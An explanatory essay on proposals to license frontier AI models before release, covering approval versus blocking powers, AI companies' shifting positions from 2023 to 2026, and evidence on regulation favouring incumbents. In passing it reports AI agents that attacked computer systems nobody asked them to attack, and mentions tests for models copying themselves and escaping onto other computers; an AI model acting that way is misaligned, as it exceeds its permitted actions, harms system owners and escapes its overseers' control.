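# Objections to Licensing Frontier AI Models Before Release

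## What a license to release an AI model would involve

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In the United States, a company that has trained one may release it to the public without any authority's permission. If a pre-approval license were required, the developer would have to apply to a public authority, and releasing the model would be illegal until the authority approved it. Governments already license new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors this way. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then published a framework that included an independent licensing body.

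In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing to medieval land law and a 1552 statute that required English pubs to hold licenses. He describes a license first as "an act of exclusion", because nobody may carry on the activity without one, and then as a source of duties for whoever holds it.

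Unlike a pub license, the proposed AI licenses would require testing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as releasing it. The paper's template is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices. The regulator's veto strengthens the testing, because a firm that needs approval will run more tests than it would otherwise choose to and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A rule that requires tests without a veto, such as the 2023 executive order that told developers of the most powerful models to report certain results, doesn't give firms this incentive. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) takes aircraft regulation as its main template and bases its detailed scheme for AI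 on the "type certification" through which the Federal Aviation Administration approves each new design of plane.

### The parts of a license

Suppose that a developer, Calder, wants to sell access to a new model, Calder 4. Calder must first find out whether the law covers the model. Salvador's scheme sets the threshold at a large amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but it is an imperfect sign of danger. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, pointed out that better algorithms can bring a large model's abilities to a smaller one, and that people can add abilities to a finished model with further training or software tools. A fixed threshold would eventually miss dangerous models. Calder 4 is well above the threshold, so Calder applies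 for a license.

The application describes the model, its safeguards, its security against theft and the tests Calder has run. In Salvador's scheme, much of this work happens earlier, while the model is still in training. The regulator and the developer draw up the requirements, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.

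*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the experiments address two questions: which dangerous capabilities the model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. The paper also called for outside experts to examine the model before release. Calder's tests and the outside ones might both find, as in one of the paper's examples, that Calder 4 can help a laboratory design vaccines but, without strong safeguards, can also predict which forms of a pathogen would escape the vaccines.

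The authority now needs a standard of safety to apply to that finding. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could do without it. They then sort models into four grades:

- A model with no severe risk needs no special restriction.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain notably uncertain, the developer limits who may receive the weights (the trained parameters that determine what a model does) and watches for new evidence, perhaps for 12 months.
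- If some uses are severely dangerous and others are safe, the developer may deploy the model behind strict safeguards.
- If no safeguard can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer should not deploy the model.

Calder 4 falls in the third grade.

Someone has to make that judgment by a set date. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent oversight body, and Altman proposed a new agency. A legislature could also give the job to an existing department. According to Salvador, FDA reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a new drug. If Calder's regulator has 90 days and doesn't decide in that time, the lack of a decision counts as a refusal and Calder may not release the model, though the missed deadline may entitle it to complain or sue.

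Suppose instead that Calder gets approval on day 80, with conditions. It must verify its customers' identities, restrict their ability to retrain the model and monitor what they do with it. The license also has to specify which later changes need a new application, because developers often update AI systems and, as Guha and colleagues noted, an update can change a model's behavior or risks.

Six months later, a researcher finds a way around the safeguards, and the authority revokes the license. Calder runs the model on its own servers, so it can cut off access the same day. If Calder had published the weights, making Calder 4 an open-weight model, revocation would stop Calder from distributing more copies, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

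Calder may appeal a refusal or revocation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect American courts to accept an approval scheme for AI. They advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure protects entitlements that someone already holds.

### From license to blocking power

If the statute kept the same threshold, evidence, standard, authority and 90-day period, but allowed Calder to release the model on day 91 unless the authority had objected, the license would become a blocking power. Calder could then release the model if the authority did not respond, whereas under a license it would have to wait for approval.

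Under a license, an authority with too few staff delays safe models along with dangerous ones, and developers and their customers have to wait. If the same authority instead has a power to block releases, it lets dangerous models through along with safe ones, which puts the public at risk. A blocking power also tends to shift the work of making a case from the developer, who must convince the authority that a model meets the standard to get a license, to the authority, which must find grounds for stopping the model.

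A legislature can give the government power to block a model without requiring a waiting period, by letting it withdraw a model that is already public. American legislators proposed powers of this general kind in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation in the Senate, and *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

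The FDA, which advocates of AI licensing hold up as a model, began its premarket review of drugs with the power to block them, but manufacturers didn't need its explicit approval. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, as Carpenter and Ezell recount, had let the federal government inspect drugs already on the market and remove them, but not block them beforehand. In 1937, a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required evidence of safety before sale but, as Salvador notes, gave the FDA only 60 days to deny a drug. If the agency didn't act in that time, the manufacturer could sell the drug. Today, manufacturers need explicit approval.

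If the authority may restart the review period each time it asks for more data, a developer can wait as long under a power to block release as under a license.

### Release, development and lighter rules

Calder needed permission to release its model, whereas a development license would require a developer to get permission before training one. Mark and Scher identify three points at which a government could require permission: training, the publication of weights, and access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Nuclear regulation already requires permission at two points, through a construction permit and an operating license. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual way to introduce approval for training. Developers would first notify the government of their largest training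 runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and in time might need approval, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do now.

The argument for requiring a license before development is that a model can do harm before it is released. Anderljung and colleagues observed that someone may steal it, that developers try models out on a small scale and use them internally before wide release, and that a developer may keep a model in-house permanently and sell only what it helps to produce. A development license covers these cases, which a release license does not, but the authority must then judge a model that does not yet exist, based on forecasts and on the developer's security and working practices.

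Licensing proposals often also include disclosure, registration, auditing or liability rules. Of these measures, only licensing stops a developer from releasing a model until the government approves it.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about the model | Release goes ahead |
| Registration | File information with the government | Release goes ahead after filing |
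| Auditing | Let an independent party check the model or the company's practices | Release goes ahead |
| Liability | Pay for harm that the model causes | Release goes ahead, and injured people may sue |
| Blocking power | Often, notify the government and wait | Release goes ahead |
| Release license | Obtain approval before release | No release |
| Development license | Obtain approval before training | No training |

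Real laws mix these instruments. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, originally combined disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The instruments' names can also mislead. Guha and colleagues note that some registration schemes involve government approval, and that a disclosure rule can be costly enough to work as a ban.

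### The 2023 case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their case starts from three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can arise in training without anyone predicting or noticing them. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use. Capabilities also spread. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on restrictive terms, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

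The paper then considers progressively stronger instruments. Voluntary standards help to build expertise, but the authors doubted that they would be enough. A supervisory authority that can impose fines gives companies a stronger reason to comply, but it penalizes them after the fact. A license applies beforehand, which matters most when the harm is irreversible. After the LLaMA leak, for example, a fine could not have retrieved the copies that strangers had already made.

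The paper called licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. It also raised objections to licensing more generally. Premature rules could lock in poor standards, and heavy ones could slow safety research. Regulators who know less than the companies they oversee are prone to regulatory capture, in which their decisions come to favor those companies. Even expert regulation can strengthen incumbents. The paper suggested remedies including subsidies for smaller developers and a mandatory waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated.

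### Objections in good faith

A good-faith objection to licensing accepts that frontier models could cause a catastrophe but disputes that licensing is the right way to prevent one. Someone who makes this objection may prefer audits, liability or a power to block releases. "Good-faith" here describes the argument rather than the motives behind it, because having money at stake doesn't determine whether a person or company argues soundly.

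Some prominent critics do not fully share the premise. Guha and colleagues compared the alarm over AI and bioweapons with a panic about synthetic biology around 2010 that came to little, and Wheeler, writing for Brookings, gave nearer harms priority over a "hypothetical apocalypse". Their points about agencies, thresholds and markets do not depend on those doubts, and someone who expects a catastrophe can adopt them. Six objections are open to such a person:

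- Licensing would protect incumbents, because established companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than startups can, as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*.
- Regulators lack the competence to judge frontier models, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a dedicated agency and workable standards could take years to establish.
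- A license would certify something that nobody can yet verify, since AI has no equivalent of the large samples and well-defined risks on which drug approval relies.
- Official approval would give false assurance, so that the public, the courts and the developers themselves relax while the danger remains.
- Waiting for approval would delay the benefits of new models, including their use in defending against other dangerous systems.
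- A government that can refuse a model could use that power for political ends, including control over what the model says.

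## What AI developers have said about licensing since 2023

Some of these objections come from companies that would need a license. OpenAI and Microsoft both supported licensing in 2023 but spoke against government approval at a Senate hearing two years later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long preferred laws that only require disclosure, but in June 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block models. The exact wording of each statement matters because a company can welcome government testing and still oppose a government veto.

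### OpenAI's request for a license in 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Senator Lindsey Graham said that building a nuclear power plant requires a license from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licenses too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away.

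Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He would also write safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before its developer may deploy it, and require audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. The word "effort" suggests that the developer would hold the license, as a bank does, but each model would have to pass the tests, so together the proposals come close to a pre-approval license.

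Altman wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for the models of the day. He said so when Senator Mazie Hirono told him she could not picture a workable scheme, and he added that such systems might be a long way off. He has loosely defined AGI as AI that can tackle complex problems at a human level in many fields.

His written statements were less definite. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. This request was weaker than the one he made aloud, since registration alone would satisfy it, though it was also broader because it covered development. Answering senators' follow-up questions that June, Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, supported registration, disclosure and licensing for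 future generations of the most capable models. He compared them to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but left open how to define the models the law would cover and how to spare smaller firms unnecessary burdens.

### Altman's reversal in 2025

Altman next testified to Congress on May 8, 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the exchange that people now quote as his rejection of licensing. The chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, criticized European regulation and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. He then asked how harmful it would be if the United States created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

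Lima-Strong's introduction describes Altman as opposing any requirement that developers vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked only about government approval. At the same hearing, Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He could also accept a government body adopting standards the industry had already developed, though he worried about setting them too early.

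His reason was competition. He argued that an AI company needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules held back any of these, customers would turn to a better product from another country. He cited Europe, where OpenAI had to launch some products late because of the "long process before a model can go out". He also told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had learned more about how the world works.

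In 2025 Altman did not distinguish between a heavy-handed process for all AI and a narrow license for the most dangerous systems, which is roughly what he had asked for in 2023. Someone can oppose the first and still want the second, so the two hearings can be reconciled, but his forecasts make it hard to draw that distinction on his behalf. In 2023 he had wanted a license for when AGI came near. In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, but he did not mention licensing. He acknowledged that AGI would create "new risk areas" and offered red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and transparency as the response.

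### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI set out its own federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it announced the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critical markup by Khan (2026) that reprints OpenAI's text and comments on it provision by provision. The markup is also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which has caused some confusion about who wrote the framework.

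OpenAI now acknowledged more dangers: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, loss of human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It proposed mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would conduct them once it had enough staff and expertise. It would recommend safeguards but would "not … approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

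If CAISI found that Calder 4 could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI's proposal would require Calder to publish the finding and explain its response, but Calder could still release the model. The government would have no power to license the model or block its release. OpenAI argued that a review should not discourage developers from releasing models gradually, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wanted developers to remain accountable for severe harms. Khan objected that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time, and that OpenAI had left the rules on liability almost entirely to Congress.

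Altman also urged lawmakers in person that week to reject pre-release approvals and fund the Commerce Department's testing instead, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

In September, OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's requests included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Euronews' headline, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026), called this a reversal. It was a reversal of OpenAI's position in May 2025, but the company had already asked for mandatory evaluation in June. The word "gate" is ambiguous. It could mean that a developer must complete an evaluation before release, as in the June proposal, or that the model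 must pass it, which would be much closer to a license.

OpenAI also endorsed a measure that would require outside reviews of AI companies' technology (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Altman said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*), but neither step gave the government a veto.

Altman's warmest comments about official review that month were about a voluntary one. The Trump administration had examined Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of hacking ability, before its release. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman called the review a "productive process" and said of its being voluntary, "But we of course did it." He expected such work with government safety institutes to become more important as models improved. His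 praise for this review does not show that he wanted reviewers to have the power to refuse a model, which OpenAI had argued against three months earlier.

In the same interview, Altman said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework for advanced AI. He blamed Congress's failure to do so on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation. Two years after the testimony, he had warned the Senate about regulation that went too far.

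### Anthropic's move from disclosure to a blocking power

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's earlier position. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons that threatened millions, or might act on its own in ways that endangered humanity. But the company did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then, he argued, could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers.

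He drew on two older ideas about regulation. One, which he associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic tradeoffs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He also cited Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which sets requirements for future models. He wrote that with a rigid list of requirements, those that turn out to matter little could easily consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks never appear on the list. A legislature cannot amend a law as quickly as a company can rewrite its own policy. This was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, on which he wrote two public letters.

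Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It backed SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026. Evidence from these disclosures would later help legislators write more precise rules.

Amodei gave this account after the fact, but it fits the laws that Anthropic supported at the time. He also wrote that most policymakers and companies could not then be persuaded to go further, and that transparency measures were "not enough" but "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's earlier restraint was thus based partly on what it thought legislators would accept, as well as on what it thought they could know.

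By June 2026, Amodei considered the risks proven. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he wrote, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting autonomously. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he thought President Trump's executive order on AI, which relied on voluntary review, should make testing mandatory.

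Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, which included duties such as regular risk reports.

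Amodei compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, but it would not require the government to approve every model, as the FAA approves every aircraft design. Testing would be mandatory, and the government could block a release or reverse it later. Calder would therefore have to submit Calder 4 for testing but would not need a license. Khan noted that OpenAI also wanted tests, but only Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a model because of a bad result.

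Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. He also proposed coordinated limits on the rate of progress, first among companies in democratic countries and then internationally. None of these steps was a license, since the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments but would not decide whether it could release a model.

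On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The proposed blocking power was broader than in June. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, it would cover the training of frontier models and their internal deployment (use within the developer's company), as well as commercial releases. Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

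Two features of the November plan resemble licensing. Amodei wrote that government agencies, or "third-party organizations they license", should do the testing, but those licenses would go to the testers, not the models. He also suggested a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors, which would delay one use of the model without requiring approval for its release. He still opposed a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

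### Microsoft and other companies

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman at the May 2025 hearing. Microsoft had backed licensing in 2023, but Smith agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", which he said would slow innovation. Later in the hearing, he explained that a joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board decided whether each OpenAI model used in Microsoft's products was safe to deploy, and that Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product. Smith therefore accepted approval before release as a business practice but opposed a legal requirement to get it from a government.

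IBM had been skeptical from the start. Its representative at the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery, wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as those in elections, and argued that existing regulators could address current dangers without waiting for a new agency. When Graham pressed her on whether AI tools should need a license, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes".

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sent no witnesses to either hearing. Google DeepMind employees helped to write *Frontier AI Regulation*, but their involvement does not commit the company to the paper's views.

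### Who rejects licensing, and who has changed position

The statements differ most clearly in what they would let the government do with a finished model.

| Company and date | Government must approve release | Government may block release | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, for future models | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license | Mandatory |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | No | Not discussed | Voluntary |
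| Microsoft, May 2025 | No | Not discussed | Company's own review |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No | No | Mandatory, once CAISI is ready |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not requested | Not requested | Disclosure of the developer's own tests |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Not requested | Yes, for four risks | Mandatory |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Not requested | Yes, including training and internal use | Mandatory |

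OpenAI has changed position twice. It had dropped its support for a license by May 2025, and in 2026 it came to support mandatory testing, but without the government veto that Altman had once wanted. Of the three companies in the table, it has opposed a veto most explicitly, since its June blueprint ruled out both a license and a power to block release. Microsoft went from supporting licensing to opposing it, and Smith objected to pre-approval in general.

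Anthropic has moved toward supporting stronger regulation throughout this period. It has not asked for licensing, but it preferred weaker measures for reasons of timing and evidence, which do not rule licensing out. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than a blocking power.

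## How licensing could protect incumbents from competition

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, OpenAI was already one of the few companies that could expect to get a license. Some critics concluded that licensing would protect such companies from competition, whether or not it improved safety. The economist George Stigler had made the general claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

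Stigler asked why an industry with political influence would seek rules when it could seek money. He argued that a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains for existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. The agency that insures bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

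Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, narrowed the claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes his view that an industry often resists the creation of a regulator but then plays a prominent part in what the regulator does. For example, industries fought the environmental and workplace safety rules of the 1970s. Peltzman's version fits frontier AI better than Stigler's, because OpenAI had turned against licensing by 2025, and a company that opposes a license can still benefit from it later.

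Airline and bank regulators could turn away a sound applicant because they thought the market had enough firms. The AI proposals would not limit the number of developers, and any developer whose model met the standard could release it. Such a license could still favor incumbents through the cost of applying, their influence over the tests, and conditions that open-weight developers cannot meet.

### Costs that weigh more on small firms

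Much of the cost of applying for a license does not depend on the applicant's size. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes the same specialists and computing time whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

Suppose that complying with the license costs each developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a rival with $50 million would spend 40%. The smaller company would have to raise its prices steeply, find investors willing to cover the cost, or stop building models that need a license.

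Legislators could exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Marsh would then pay nothing, but a company whose revenue reached $500 million would owe $20 million. That is 4% of its revenue, twenty times Calder's share. If the company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit, it needs another $100 million in sales to recover the cost. It might prefer to stay just below the threshold or sell itself to Calder. Legislators could reduce this jump in cost by phasing the duties in as revenue grows, or by having the government run and pay for the tests.

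Such exemptions fit a pattern Stigler noticed. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation often treats them generously. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

The $20 million is hypothetical, but medical device companies have reported similar costs. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers (2025) cites a survey of 204 firms, most of them young. They reported that meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for one in the highest risk class.

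Waiting for approval also hurts a small firm more than a large one. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter observes in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a delay to one product may cripple a start-up, while an established company can absorb the lost income. During a 90-day review, Calder still earns money from its older models, but Marsh must pay its staff from savings if it has nothing else to sell.

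### Influence over the tests

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an authority would need their help to write its standards. Stigler described what can happen when rivals help write technical rules. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, every state limited truck size and weight, ostensibly to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found stricter limits where railroads were more exposed to truck competition. He also found looser limits where the roads were better, so the public interest still had some influence.

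An AI standard could have a similar effect without any bad faith. Suppose Calder's engineers advise the authority to require software that screens every conversation for dangerous requests, because Calder already uses such software and trusts it. Calder can then comply at almost no extra cost. A rival that uses a different method, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, must either add screening software or persuade the authority that its own method works equally well.

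In his Brookings article, former FCC chairman Wheeler calls a license "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". At the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum, he saw licensees gain influence over their regulator. He recalls that broadcast licenses once carried expectations about fairness, competition and a diversity of voices, but these weakened or disappeared at the industry's urging. Exclusive rights gave license holders economic power, which they turned into political power and used to protect their position.

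The word "inherently" is too strong. A spectrum license has to exclude competitors because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, whereas two AI developers can both release safe models. But Wheeler's account of how duties erode does not depend on scarcity, and it would also apply to his own proposal for a new agency that enforces standards without issuing licenses. He expects industry, government and civil society to develop those standards together. Incumbents could influence that process too, though they would gain less from it if nobody needed permission to compete.

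Even a regulator that nobody has captured may give incumbents an advantage. Carpenter's 2004 paper models a regulator that has no favorites among firms and learns about a product's dangers from a series of tests. Waiting has value because each result makes the regulator more certain. It approves the product once the benefit of approval outweighs both the possible damage to its own reputation and the value of further evidence. The regulator already knows a good deal about a firm that has submitted many products, so it needs less new evidence and decides sooner. In the model, the familiar firm keeps this advantage even when its safety reputation is worse than the industry average.

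In Carpenter's model, the first product in a market also gets faster approval, even if later ones are better, because patients who lack a treatment press the regulator to approve one. Customers might likewise press for approval of the first AI model with some valuable new ability, then press less for a rival's equivalent. Carpenter cites Mary Olson's study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which firms with more employees, more research spending and more applications received faster decisions.

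A license could therefore favor large developers even if they have not captured the regulator. Measures against capture, such as the waiting period that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for former regulators, would not remove this advantage. Published tests that leave reviewers little discretion might help more, because a newcomer could pass them without a track record.

### Conditions that open-weight developers cannot meet

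A developer that publishes its models' weights may be unable to get some licenses, however much it spends. Calder could meet the conditions of its license because customers used the model on Calder's own servers. A developer cannot check or restrict users once they have downloaded the model.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argues that a regulator that insists on such a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. An open-weight model with the same training and data as an approved closed one could not offer the same guarantee, because anyone could retrain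 it.

Howard called licensing "a potent centralization force". He expected the licensed companies' lead to grow because their employees could study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, while everyone else could use it only as a service. He also warned that the board issuing the licenses might become the most powerful group in the world.

He addressed his argument to people who expect AI to become extremely powerful. If AI's abilities level off, he wrote, needless regulation would be unfortunate but tolerable. If they keep growing, exclusion from the best models would matter far more, and people might resort to theft, bribery or violence to get them. He preferred regulating risky uses, holding people liable for misuse and letting defenders work with open models.

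Howard also thought the controls would fail, since people can easily copy weights and could pool home computers to train new models. This seems to undercut his fear of concentration, because a company can't monopolize a model that everyone can copy. He could answer that the copies would go first to people with money or few scruples, while law-abiding users kept to the restricted service.

It is harder to defend his claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Developers use their models internally before release, and Howard himself expected models to be stolen. The open-weight objection also has a direct answer. If publishing Calder 4's weights would let strangers remove its safeguards and get help with a pathogen, then the license is meant to stop publication, and weaker competition is one of its downsides.

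That reply covers only dangerous models. Under the grades that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, a developer could publish the weights of a model with no severe risk. Their test of added risk might also let a new model pass if an equally capable one were already free to download. The open-weight objection is strongest against an authority that ignores which models people can already download and requires developers to control how every model is used.

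Wheeler saw open models as a way around the license and compared their users to pirate radio operators. He thought free models help competition but leave a large gap in the protection that a license offers. This weakens his claim that licensing protects incumbents, since people who can use free models have less need to buy from license holders. Both points can hold if open models lag behind the frontier, because licensing would then protect incumbents only at the top of the market.

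### Entry into other industries

Drug regulation offers the best-known evidence. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon found that the number of firms introducing at least one new drug fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 34 in 1962–66 and 23 in 1967–71. The four largest firms' share of innovation, measured by early sales of new drugs, rose from 24% in the first period to 48.7% in the last, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%.

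A comparison over time cannot show that the law caused the change. Some economists thought that research had become less productive because drug companies had already made the easy discoveries. That should have affected other countries too, so Grabowski and Vernon drew on a comparison with Britain, where regulation was lighter. The cost of developing a new drug had risen in both countries but more in the United States, and they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) also used British trends as a control and found that FDA rules severely reduced the research productivity of small American firms. The largest firms apparently gained overall, because the sales they won from weakened competitors outweighed a modest loss of productivity.

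Thomas's finding is close to what critics of AI licensing fear, but the 1962 law tightened a review system that already existed. Under the 1938 law, reviews took seven months on average, and by the late 1950s companies introduced more than 50 new drugs a year. Drug companies could innovate quickly under government review before sale, and the problems began when the FDA demanded much more evidence. By the early 1970s, a new drug took eight to ten years to develop. AI licensing would have a comparable effect only if its tests became as demanding, relative to the cost of a model, as the FDA's became for drugs.

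Large drug companies also benefited from being able to sell a drug abroad while they waited for American approval. By 1972–74, about two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain arrived there first or were still unavailable in the United States. If an AI license covered only domestic release, a developer with foreign customers could likewise earn money during the review.

Rogers studied medical devices, where the FDA sometimes moves an established type of device into a less strictly regulated class. He compared the types that moved with similar ones that did not, before and after the change. In 12 cases, the FDA moved a type from Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence and full approval, to Class II, which usually requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Entry by new firms rose by 600%, from about one firm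 a decade for each type of device to about seven. When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, which generally requires only registration, entry rose by 72%. The largest gains in innovation came from small firms with little regulatory experience.

Established companies benefited as well. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, Fiedler noted that after device types moved from Class III to Class II, companies introduced 2.3 more devices a year, up from 0.5, and that only about 30% of the increase came from new entrants. Strict approval had thus also kept established device makers out of one another's markets.

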